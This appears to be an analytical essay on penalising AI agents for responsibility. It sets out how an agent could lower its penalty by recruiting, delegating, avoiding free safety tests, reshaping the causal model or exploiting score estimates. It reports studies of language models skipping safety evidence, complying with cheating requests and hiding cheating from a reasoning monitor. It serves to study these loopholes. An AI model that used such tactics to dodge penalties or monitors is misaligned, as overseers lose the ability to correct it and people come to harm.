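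A single late joiner does no extra harm, since six others have already made the harm certain. But none of these scores depends on the order in which agents join. When the sixteenth contributor arrives, the first contributor's score falls too, so an agent that expects fifteen others to contribute can join at the start and still end up with the lower score.

Suppose all the agents are alike, and taking part is worth 1 to each of them whether or not the harm happens. There are then two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, five agents take part, there is no harm and no penalty, and nobody wants to be the sixth. In the other, everyone takes part, the harm is certain, and nobody gains by leaving. To get from the first to the second, two agents have to join at once under the but-for test, six under the Shapley value and eleven under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which makes the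 last the most robust of the three on this measure.

Uncertainty about how many others will contribute also helps deter an agent. Suppose an agent thinks that it will be the sixth contributor with probability p, and that otherwise a huge crowd will contribute. Its expected penalty under the but-for test or the degree of responsibility is about 10p, so a 10% chance of being decisive is enough to deter it. Under the Shapley value, the chance has to be 60%.

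### What people do when they may not be needed

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. They got €10 if they agreed and nothing if they refused. In the other, 128 people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with the same payments, about eight mice that would all die if even one member agreed. The share who agreed was 46.0% among people deciding alone and 58.6% in the groups. All the mice died in every group. (They were healthy animals that laboratories had no use for and would otherwise have gassed, so the experiment saved some of them. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

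Group members who thought everyone else might refuse, so that their own choice would matter, were less likely to agree. Of those certain that their choice would make no difference, 17.9% still refused. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the participants followed a rule regardless of what others did. A penalty on an agent's own conduct is supposed to make the agent behave in this way.

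One person's agreement was enough to kill the mice, so if m people agreed, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value both give each of them a 1/m share. With eight deaths, each person's penalty is 8/m, which is at least one mouse because a group has only eight members. An agent with this penalty would have been no readier to kill in a group than alone. Sharing the penalty makes a harm more attractive only if the number of contributors grows faster than the harm. The participants were readier to kill in a group, so they seem to have acted more like agents scored on the but-for test.

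Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups, one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups that decided simultaneously. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 points in the groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. Participants had greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive, and some of them learned that it was smaller. An agent that estimated the chance correctly from the start would presumably have kept the money sooner.

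The closest match to late joining is a version in which the members of 30 groups chose one after another and knew what earlier members had done. In the first round, about 32% of those who chose while the donation was intact kept the money. Once someone had cancelled it, about 95% did. Only two groups donated. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses, reasoned the same way in an interview that Falk and colleagues quote. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, though he added that this was no excuse.

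### Recruiting

An agent that can recruit more contributors can lower its own penalty. With λ = 10, each of six contributors has a penalty of 10 under Chockler and Halpern's rule. A seventh contributor lowers this to 5, and an eighth to 3.33. Under the but-for test, the seventh removes the whole penalty. Under the Shapley value, the penalty falls only from 1.67 to 1.43 and then to 1.25, so this score gives the least reason to recruit, though it also deters least.

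Suppose that taking part is worth 6 to the agent instead of 1. It would refuse to be the sixth contributor, because its penalty would be 10. If it can bring in a seventh, its penalty falls to 5, so it takes part. Without a penalty, it would have joined as the sixth, and any of the six could have prevented the harm by backing out. The penalty leads it to recruit a seventh, after which no contributor can prevent the harm alone.

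Recruiting is harder if the recruits carry the same penalty. A newcomer with a gain of 1 loses 4 by becoming the seventh contributor, so the recruiter has to pay it at least 4 of the 5 that the recruiter saves. An eighth would lose 2.33, more than the 1.67 that the recruiter would save, so recruiting stops there unless the other contributors help to pay. A recruit with no penalty, such as a person or another company's software, gains 1 by joining and needs no payment. The recruiter keeps the whole saving each time, so it has a reason to continue.

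Another problem with unpenalised recruits is that they reduce the total penalty under the Shapley value. If every contributor is penalised, their penalties add up to 10 however many there are, so recruiting only redistributes the total. If six contributors are penalised and six recruits aren't, the first six receive a total penalty of 5. The other half of the score is assigned to the recruits, whose choices it can't affect.

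One fix is to count recruiting as part of what the agent did. Let A = 1 if the agent takes part and brings in a seventh contributor, and A = 0 if it does neither. Setting A to 0 removes two contributors and leaves five, which is too few to cause the harm, so the agent scores 1. The score is still 1 if the agent brings in two recruits or twenty. Braham and van Hees similarly add up a firm's separate acts of dumping. If the seventh contributor would have come anyway, setting A to 0 leaves six, and the score is 1/2 again.

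This repair requires a record of who recruited whom. It also treats the recruit's decision as a consequence of the agent's, although the recruit was free to refuse. Whether an agent can lower its penalty by delegating a harm also depends on whether the recruit's decision is treated this way.

### Delegating

The simplest form of delegation is a chain. Let A = 1 if the agent gives an order, D = 1 if its delegate carries the order out, and H = 1 if the harm happens. The equations are D = A and H = D. If we set A to 0, D and H both become 0. No other variable has to be changed first for the harm to depend on the order, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. The delegate also scores 1. Adding more intermediaries doesn't lower the agent's score, because changing A still changes every later variable in the chain.

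Using two delegates, each able to cause the harm alone, doesn't lower the agent's penalty either. The equation is then H = max(D1, D2), which Halpern uses for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. Each delegate scores 1/2, because the harm depends on one delegate only if the other drops out. The agent still scores 1, because withdrawing the order stops both.

If the delegate might refuse, the agent's degree of blame falls. For example, if there is a 40% chance that the delegate complies, the agent's expected responsibility is 0.4. The harm also becomes less likely in the same proportion, so this isn't a loophole.

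An agent can lower its penalty by delegating when the score discounts harm that passes through somebody else's free choice. Accounts of complicity usually include such a discount. In Anthropic's constitution, for example, a locksmith whose student breaks into a house is less culpable than a locksmith who breaks in himself. Richens and colleagues mention a compromise that gives direct harm a weight of 10 and harm through others a weight of 5. Under those weights, an agent that gains 6 from a unit of harm won't do it itself but will order somebody else to do it.

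If each further free choice halves the weight again, the penalty falls to 2.5 with two intermediaries, 1.25 with three and 0.63 with four. An agent that gains only 1 from the harm would then use four intermediaries, assuming that involving them doesn't reduce its gain. The discount is reasonable for a locksmith with a dishonest pupil, but not for an agent that chose the other person in order to get the harm done.

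A designer could therefore withhold the reduction from an agent that intends the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention works fairly well here: an agent that would have no reason to give the order if the harm were certain anyway should receive the full penalty. A shopkeeper who gets the same price for a knife whatever the buyer does with it would keep the reduction, like the lookout on a flat fee. English law makes a similar distinction. Since 1861, courts have been able to punish somebody who procures an offence as if they had committed it.

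This repair requires knowing what the agent gains and where the gain comes from. It also gives the discount to a go-between who knows what the order is for and passes it on for a flat fee.

### How people treat those who delegate

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012) measured how large a discount people give. Its main treatment had 144 students in groups of four, each with a decider, a possible delegate and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points equally, give 9 each to himself and the delegate and 1 to each receiver, or hand the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. Afterwards one of the receivers could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

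Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from deciders who chose the unfair split themselves. When the decider delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, receivers took 1.31 from the decider and 3.96 from the delegate. Deciders seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% in a version without punishment. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and receivers didn't become harsher towards it.

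Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, a decider who delegated would still score 1, the maximum, because he could have chosen the fair split and so the unfair result depended on his delegating. The delegate would also score 1. But the receivers punished the decider less than a third as much as if he had made the unfair choice himself.

Bartling and Fischbacher's own formal measure holds a player responsible for raising the probability of the bad outcome above what an observer expected before the move. It gives the delegating decider 0.02 and the delegate 0.98. On average, people asked in a separate session expected the unfair split about 36% of the time before the decider moved and 34% of the time once he had delegated, so most of them saw delegation as changing very little. The measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions. It would be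 a poor penalty, though, since an agent could score near 0 by handing its decisions to anyone no worse than agents in its position usually are.

In another version, deciders could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of landing on the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the decider, compared with 4.64 when the decider chose the unfair split directly. People punish a decider somewhat less for leaving a harm to chance, and much less for leaving it to a person who could have chosen otherwise.

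Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked at what happens when the delegate is a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported them for money, with higher numbers earning more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting, the share depended on how they gave their instructions:

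| How the participant instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people get the dishonest result without having to describe it. In a causal model, the dial setting causes the false reports just as a written rule would, because setting the dial to accuracy would have produced true reports. A score based on the Halpern–Pearl definition would therefore treat the dial setting and the written rule alike, if the model includes the dial.

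In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 people and several language models acted as agents. In the die task, participants didn't ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people, and in a task about declaring income for tax the difference was small. However, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that people carried out 42% of requests for full cheating in the die task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task the rates were 26% and 61%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

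If these rates were the agent's own estimates, its degree of blame for the same instruction would be 0.42 with a human delegate and 0.93 with GPT-4. The score is correctly lower with the human, because a person who might refuse is a safeguard that an obedient machine doesn't provide. But an agent whose reward depends on the cheating may still prefer the machine. With λ = 10, the ratio of gain to penalty is the same for both delegates, so an agent that gains more than 10 from the cheating does best with the delegate most likely to comply.

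*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose who would divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

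### Charging every contributor in full

If the penalty keeps the Halpern–Pearl test for causes but drops the grading, any agent whose act was an actual cause scores 1, so recruiting others no longer dilutes its penalty. A late joiner receives the full penalty of 10 whether it is the seventh or the seven hundredth to join, and so does every agent in a chain of delegation.

Giving each contributor the whole penalty discourages ordinary cooperation. Suppose 100 people could run a project that is worth 0.05 to each of them and has a 1% chance of causing the harm, and that everyone's work would count as a cause. The project is worth 5 in total, and the expected penalty for one harm is 0.1. If each person faces the whole penalty, each expects to lose 0.1 for a gain of 0.05 and drops out. If they share the penalty equally, each expects to lose 0.001 and the project goes ahead. Giving everyone the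 whole penalty also has the same problem as the flat ban on contributing, since the bus driver is penalized as much as the members he drives to the vote.

Full charging seems most defensible when a designer limits it to a short list of very serious harms, for which losing some harmless projects is acceptable.

### Charging the group

Bengt Holmström explained in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982) why shares tend to be too weak. If team members divide exactly what they produce together, nobody receives the full value of their own effort, so each does too little. He showed that no way of dividing the output solves this as long as the shares add up to the whole. He proposed dropping that requirement and penalising every member if the team falls short, even if the penalties add up to more than the loss.

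Under the Shapley value, an agent can lower its penalty by involving others. The shares add up to the harm, so one of six contributors is penalized for only a sixth of it, even if that agent could have prevented all of it. If each member of the group instead receives a penalty equal to the full harm, here 10, whenever it happens, a decisive member is penalized for all of it. Recruiting others doesn't lower this penalty, because it is the same with six contributors or sixty.

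But the charge also falls on members who refused. An agent that expects six others to go ahead will be charged 10 whether or not it joins, so it joins as the seventh to gain 1. The agent-neutral penalty fails in the same way at 11–0. Group charging works when the members can decide together, or when they are copies that run the same policy and so make the same choice. Otherwise it mainly gives each member a reason to police the others. Somebody also has to decide who belongs to the group.

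The table compares the rules for a harm that needs six contributors, with λ = 10.

| Rule | Cost to an agent of joining as the seventh | Saving to one of six when it recruits a seventh |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| Degree of responsibility | 5 | 5 |
| The same, with recruiting counted as part of the act | 5 | 0 |
| Full charge to each contributor | 10 | 0 |
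| Full charge to each member of the group | 0 | 0 |

Another kind of group charge covers only the responsibility that individual scores leave out. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases the responsibility of developers, operators and other parties on how far the harm's probability would fall without each one's contribution, and on whether that party could have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to an "institutional layer" of bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. If seven parties contribute to a harm that needs only six, removing any one of them doesn't lower its probability, so each scores 0 and the institutions get all the responsibility. The institutions may be the right ones to compensate the victims, but the seven contributors receive no penalty and so have no reason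 to stop.

### Harm that no single member could have averted

Sardianos and colleagues call the spreading of an act over interchangeable agents, until none of them is a but-for cause, "attribution laundering". To detect it, they propose a number for the group as a whole, which they call the synergy residual. Let v(S) be how much the probability of the harm would fall if the agents in a set S had done nothing while everyone else remained free to react. With 𝒜 as the set of all the agents, the residual is

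ρ = [v(𝒜) − the sum of v({a}) over every agent a] / v(𝒜).

It compares the harm the whole group would have prevented by doing nothing with the sum of the harm each member would have prevented by dropping out alone.

When seven people contribute to a harm that needs six, there would have been no harm if all seven had done nothing, so v(𝒜) = 1. If only one had dropped out, the harm would still have happened, so v({a}) = 0 for each of them. Then ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value, which means that the group caused a harm no single member could have averted. If a member recruits an eighth contributor, ρ stays at 1.

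Suppose three agents act in series. One drafts a fraudulent payment, another approves it and another sends it, and any of them could have stopped it. Each v({a}) is 1, so the residual is ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A residual at or below 0 normally means that at least one individual was decisive and so gets a nonzero individual score.

Many real groups mix the two structures, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in them. A small example suggests that it may not reflect redundancy among delegates. Suppose one agent gives an order to two delegates, either of whom could carry it out alone. Only the agent giving the order was decisive, so ρ = (1 − 1)/1 = 0, the same as for somebody who acts alone. If another necessary agent stands above the first, ρ falls to −1, although the delegates are as interchangeable as before.

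Sardianos and colleagues intend the residual as evidence for investigators, and it doesn't determine whom to charge. A designer who wanted to base a penalty on it could score individuals normally and switch to full charging when ρ is close to 1. This would penalize the seventh contributor without fully charging every member of an ordinary chain. It would miss the two delegates, because their but-for scores and the residual are all 0.

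Sardianos and colleagues also propose a warning that works before the harm is complete, based on how agents are connected. If no single agent lies on every path to a serious action, the system flags the action and can hold it until a person approves. Engineers often build in alternative paths so that a service keeps running when one part fails. Sardianos and colleagues accept that such systems would also look like laundering, and that with a badly chosen threshold the warning would either overwhelm its operators or never go off.

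## Could an agent lower its penalty by changing what it knows or how the event is modelled?

An agent can also lower its score without involving anybody else. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a doctor has a degree of blame of 0 because he did not know about his drug's side effects. An agent penalized for blame might therefore prefer not to find out about the side effects of its own actions.

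### Would a penalised agent refuse a free test?

The answer depends on the form of the penalty, as this invented example shows. One patient in five has an allergy that makes a drug fatal, and a free test shows who has it. Treating a patient is worth 1 to the agent, leaving him untreated is worth 0, and λ is 10. If an allergic patient dies of the drug, his death depends entirely on the treatment, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1.

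Without the test, the agent's degree of blame for treating is 0.2, and treating is worth 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, so the agent leaves the patient untreated and gets 0. With the test, it treats the four in five patients who aren't allergic and gets 0.8 on average, so it takes the test.

Suppose the designer instead uses a cap, which allows any action with a degree of blame of up to 0.25 and imposes no other penalty. Without the test, the agent may treat everyone, because its blame is 0.2, and it gets 1. With the test, the cap forbids treating the allergic patients, and the agent gets 0.8. The agent therefore prefers to treat everyone without testing, which kills one patient in five.

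The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that free information never lowers the expected utility of somebody who maximises it. After the test, such an agent can still do whatever it would have done without it. Let V(p) be the most the agent can expect if it thinks the patient is allergic with probability p. Under the proportional penalty,

V(p) = max(0, 1 − 10p).

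The test changes p = 0.2 to p = 0 for four patients in five and to p = 1 for the fifth, so it gives the agent 0.8 × V(0) + 0.2 × V(1) = 0.8, compared with V(0.2) = 0 without it. Because V is the larger of two straight lines, it never bends downwards, so its average over the test results can't be below its value before the test. Under the cap, V(p) is instead 1 up to p = 0.25 and 0 above it. A test that raises p above 0.25 can take away a permission the agent had, so Good's argument fails.

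Caps are a natural way to write safety rules. For example, the system that trained driverless cars to merge kept predicted danger within fixed limits. A designer can keep the cap and add a proportional penalty beneath it. Treating without the test is then worth 1 − 0.2λ, which is below 0.8 once λ exceeds 1. In general, λ must exceed the agent's gain from treating a patient. If the gain is larger than λ, the agent again has a reason not to test.

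Even a proportional penalty can reward ignorance if it uses the wrong measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, without its discount for costs, compares an act with the alternative that is least harmful given what the agent knows. Suppose an untreated patient will die, and each of two drugs cures the half of patients that the other kills. A free test shows which drug a patient needs. The agent earns 1 for prescribing the first drug and nothing for the second. Without the test, both drugs carry the same risk, so prescribing the first has a blameworthiness of 0 and the agent gets 1. With the test, it has to prescribe the second drug to half the patients to avoid a penalty of 10, so it gets 0.5 on average. The agent therefore does better by skipping the test, and half the patients die as a result.

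Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame doesn't have this fault. Prescribing either drug without testing has a degree of blame of 0.5, because the other drug would have saved every patient who dies, so the agent takes the test. Blameworthiness gives the same answer if "test, then prescribe" is among the alternatives, but then somebody has to list the tests the agent could have carried out.

### How often people and language models choose not to look

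People decline free information fairly often. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, the $6 option gave another person $1 and the $5 option gave that person $5. In the other version, the other person's payments were swapped. Participants could click a button to find out which version they were in. They chose less generously than people who saw all the payments from the start, and Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment under the same title, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment.

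Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choice would affect others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. By Good's argument, a person who weighs other people's losses in proportion would never do worse by clicking. Some people who didn't click were probably selfish and had no use for the information. But the fall in altruism suggests that others would have given up the dollar had they known, so they seem to feel guiltier about a known harm than a suspected one.

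In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four language models a similar choice. Each model had to decide whether to launch a product, such as a hospital system, at once or look at safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and a cancelled launch earned 0. The table shows how often each model looked in a follow-up experiment on 50 scenarios.

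| Model | Free | Costs 60 points | Free, but a finding creates a duty to fix the problem and may cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |

When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%. So o3 was mostly avoiding evidence that could get the launch cancelled. The capped agent has the same reason not to test, since it loses its permission to treat if the result is bad. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because the models had been reluctant to look in them, so the rates are not typical. In the main benchmark, all four models looked more often when they were similarly warned that asking for a report could lead to cancellation. None of the models was under a responsibility penalty.

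The models also responded weakly to the stated probability of a problem. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased the rate of looking by at most 21 percentage points. If every problem would have made the launch fail, looking saves on average 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. When looking used up 60 points, a model that maximised its points would therefore have looked when the probability was 70% but not when it was 10%.

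Tafveez's results also bear on how a designer would measure blame, because the degree of blame depends on the agent's beliefs, and the obvious source for a language model's beliefs is its stated reasons. When a model skipped the evidence, the classifier never labelled its reasons as strategic ignorance. But the labelling procedure gave priority to expected-value reasoning whenever a model compared outcomes, and most did. When Tafveez reworded a scenario so that the evidence was a named report, 48% to 80% of the selected decisions changed, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the report.

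Even a proportional penalty fails if it relies on the agent's stated beliefs. Suppose the agent with the allergic patients thinks the risk is 0.2 but reports 0. Its recorded blame is 0, so treating everybody without the test is worth 1, more than the 0.8 it would get by testing. Training on such a penalty would reward the agent for understating risks. A designer can instead use an independent estimate of the risk, which means scoring the agent on the beliefs it should have had.

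### What the agent should have known

Chockler and Halpern point out that legal theories differ in whether they use the beliefs a person had before acting, the beliefs he should have had or the beliefs he had afterwards. A lawyer could argue for using the beliefs the doctor should have had, because the medical literature documents the side effects well.

The law has a narrower rule, the doctrine of wilful blindness, for people who deliberately avoid finding out. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a case about inducing patent infringement. A person counts as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The capped agent would probably not count as knowing, since a risk of 0.2 is far from "highly probable".

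The designer could catch this by judging the agent on what it should have known, calculating blame for each patient from the beliefs that the free test would have produced. Treating an allergic patient then has a blame of 1, whether or not the agent tested him, so the agent can be sure of staying under the cap only by testing or by treating nobody. Language models seem to apply a similar standard when they judge people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models rated how responsible patients were for illnesses linked to their own behaviour. They gave similar ratings to patients who knew the risks and patients who could easily have found out, but much lower ratings to patients with no access to the information.

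Somebody has to decide which tests an agent should have carried out, and a standard that requires too many can stop the agent from treating anyone. If ten tests each cost 0.1 and the agent has to do them all, testing costs 1 and treating brings in at most 1, so it treats nobody. Leaving the decision to the agents' developer is risky too, because a developer whose agents score better under a short list of tests has a reason to keep the list short. Similarly, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tug owners were liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though few other tug owners had them. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade may lag behind and that courts must in the end decide what precautions it has to take.

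### Which variables the model contains

The k in Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k+1) counts variables, so the score depends on how the modeller divides up the event. Suppose an agent has ten accomplices, and what any one of the eleven does would be enough to cause the harm. If each accomplice has a variable, ten variables have to change before the harm depends on what the agent does, and the agent scores 1/11. If one variable stands for all ten accomplices, only one has to change, and the agent scores 1/2. An agent that supplies the model therefore has an incentive to give each accomplice a separate variable.

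Merging variables can also reduce the score to 0. Suppose the modeller of an 11–0 vote replaces ten of the members with one variable for the number of votes their party casts for the order. If that variable can take any value from 0 to 10, changing it from 10 to 5 makes the remaining member decisive, and she scores 1/2 instead of 1/6. If the party always votes as a bloc, the variable can only be 0 or 10. The order fails at 0 and passes at 10 whatever she does, so she isn't a cause and scores 0.

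To stop an agent from lowering its score by splitting up its accomplices, the modeller can add variables for whatever controls several of them at once. Suppose the agent's accomplice is a script that attempts the same harm 99 times, and each attempt would succeed. The agent scores 1/100 if the model has a variable for each attempt, but 1/2 if it also has a variable for whether the script starts, because changing that variable stops all 99 attempts. But most groups have a shared cause of this kind, such as a leader or a recruitment message. If the modeller always includes it, an agent in a group where anyone could cause the harm alone scores 1/2 whether it has one accomplice or a thousand.

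Chockler and Halpern's weights are another option. If the variable for the gang weighs as much as ten people, the agent's score is 1/(10 + 1) = 1/11 under either model. But the agent could then lower its penalty by persuading others that its accomplices should weigh more.

A modeller can also change the score by ruling out contingencies. Suppose the modeller considers the other ten members so loyal to their party that no setting in which they switch is allowed. No contingency then makes the last member decisive, so she scores 0, and so does everyone else by the same reasoning. A designer could block this by always allowing a setting in which a person refuses. This rule is harder to apply when the accomplice is a machine that can't refuse, and the designer has to decide whether somebody could have switched it off.

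An agent's penalty can also depend on other people's motives. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Hart and Honoré, A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. Just as the fire is about to go out, B pours oil on it and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré count only B as a cause. Chockler and Halpern say A is also a cause if B acted only because he saw the flames, but not if B would have started a fire anyway. They give A a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in the first case, though their definition seems to give 1, since the forest would not have burned without A's cigarette. Either way, A's penalty depends on whether B would have started a fire anyway, which A has a reason to claim and others can't easily check.

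Most of these opportunities would disappear if somebody else built the model before the agent acted. But a model fixed in advance has no variables for methods that nobody foresaw, and an agent seeking a low penalty has a reason to find such methods.

### How somebody describes the harm

Mu and Najib hold agents responsible only for the part of an outcome that they could have avoided. This part, the attributable value, is the probability of the outcome given what the agents did, minus the lowest probability they could have achieved together. It is 0 if the outcome is certain whatever anyone does, so describing a harm broadly enough leaves nobody responsible. For example, both cars at the snowy junction score 0 for the outcome "crash or pass", because one or the other always happens.

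Even a moderately broader description of the harm can lower an agent's penalty. Suppose one official decides alone whether to divert the village's water. If the harm is "this village loses its water", he scores 1 − 0 = 1 for giving the order. If the harm is "some village in the province goes short of water this year", which would have happened with probability 0.9 anyway, he scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With λ = 10, his penalty falls from 10 to 1, so a gain of 3 is enough for him to give the order.

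The official is a counterexample to Mu and Najib's theorem that broadening an outcome never lowers anyone's score as long as the broader outcome is avoidable, meaning that its probability can be below 1. He can bring that probability down to 0.9 by refusing, yet broadening the outcome lowers his score. Their proof correctly shows that a broader outcome is at least as probable whichever agents' behaviour we hold fixed, but the score depends on the differences between these probabilities, which can shrink when the outcome is broadened.

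Descriptions can also be too narrow. If the harm is "the villagers lose their water by a vote of 11–0", every member is decisive, because one change of mind would make it 10–1. This avoids dilution, but the same approach also counts against members who oppose the order. If one member votes against it and the harm is "the villagers lose their water by a vote of 10–1", her vote is decisive too, because the order would have passed 11–0 with her support, so she scores 1 for opposing it.

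So a designer has to fix the description in advance, probably as a list of harms to particular people that leaves out how they come about. That blocks both ways of lowering the penalty, but an agent gets no penalty for a harm that isn't on the list.

### An agent that can change its default

Penalties that cut harm off separately for each victim count only the harm an agent does beyond some default act, so the agent can lower its penalty if it can make its default worse. Suppose the default is the agent's average behaviour over the past ten days, each harmful order is worth 3 to it, and the penalty weight λ is 10. With a clean record, its first harmful order brings a penalty of 10 and a net loss of 7. If it repeats the order every day, the penalty falls to 9 on the second day, when its average is 0.1, and to zero by the eleventh, when every order in its record is harmful. Its total gains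 exceed its total penalties from the nineteenth day onwards, so an agent that plans that far ahead does better by corrupting the default.

Researchers met similar problems when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalised an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, compared with a baseline. They looked at three baselines:

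- **The starting state.** The agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people make. In one test, this means taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it.
- **What would have happened had the agent never acted.** This gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can lower its penalty by putting the vase back to be smashed.
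- **What would happen if the agent did nothing at this step.** Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

The stepwise baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues also used, leaves a different loophole. The agent is penalised for a change only once, because the change then becomes part of its baseline. Stuart Armstrong pointed out around 2020 that an agent could exploit this by building a second agent, whose later actions would happen even if the first agent did nothing.

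Later work moved away from choosing a single state as the baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), suggested training an agent on an objective that ignores its influence on certain delicate parts of the world. For a responsibility penalty, the default could be one of these parts. The designer would calculate what the default would have been without the agent's earlier acts, so ten days of harmful orders would not change it.

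That calculation needs a causal model of how the default comes about. It also ignores some changes that should count. For example, Bob's payment for his golf clubs should change the shop's default, even though the shop's own sale led to the payment. The designer therefore has to separate legitimate changes from self-serving ones, such as an agent signing a contract so that a harmful delivery becomes its default.

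### Exploiting an estimate of the score

Aleksandrowicz and colleagues, among others, have shown that exact scores can be very hard to compute, so a trained agent's penalty would usually be based on an estimate. An incomplete search can underestimate the degree of responsibility but never overestimate it, because any contingency that passes the causal test with k changes proves that the score is at least 1/(k+1). The agent can therefore lower its penalty by making events so complicated that the search misses its contribution. If the search stops at three changes, it gives a score of 0 to an agent whose true score is 1/6, which takes five changes to find.

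A cautious designer could assign a score of 1 when the search is unfinished, unless someone proves the score is lower. This removes the incentive for agents to complicate their work, but it also penalises those whose work is complicated for good reasons. A milder rule would use the highest score that hasn't been ruled out. After a complete but unsuccessful search of up to three changes, that would be 1/5.

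Errors in both directions also help an agent that can choose between many ways of doing the same harm. Suppose each way has a true score of 0.5 and is worth 3 to the agent. At λ = 10 the penalty should be 5, so the agent should refuse them all. But if the estimated score is right for 90% of them and 0.2 for the rest, the penalty for those falls to 2 and the act becomes worthwhile. An agent with only one way of doing the harm has a 10% chance of getting such a low estimate. If the errors are independent, an agent that can compare 20 ways has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of finding at least one.

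If the errors come from random sampling, as when a program estimates a Shapley value from a sample of the orders in which agents could join, the designer can draw a new sample after the agent has chosen. The agent then can't pick an action because the new sample happens to underestimate its penalty. This doubles some of the computing, and it doesn't correct errors that a learned model makes every time.

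Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such errors grow in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large model's scores for a language model's answers as the true scores and trained smaller proxy models to predict them. When they optimised answers against a proxy, its scores kept rising, while the true scores rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall. Stopping early therefore helps, but the designer needs a trusted measure to know when to stop, and gives up whatever improvement further training would have brought.

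A penalty can also teach an agent to hide the evidence the penalty relies on. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A second model could detect the cheating by reading this reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that the second one flagged, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. A blame score that took an agent's beliefs from its written reasoning would encourage agents to do the same. Baker and colleagues recommend not training strongly against such reasoning, even if the model behaves worse as a result. A designer who followed this advice could use the reasoning to investigate an agent but not to penalise it.
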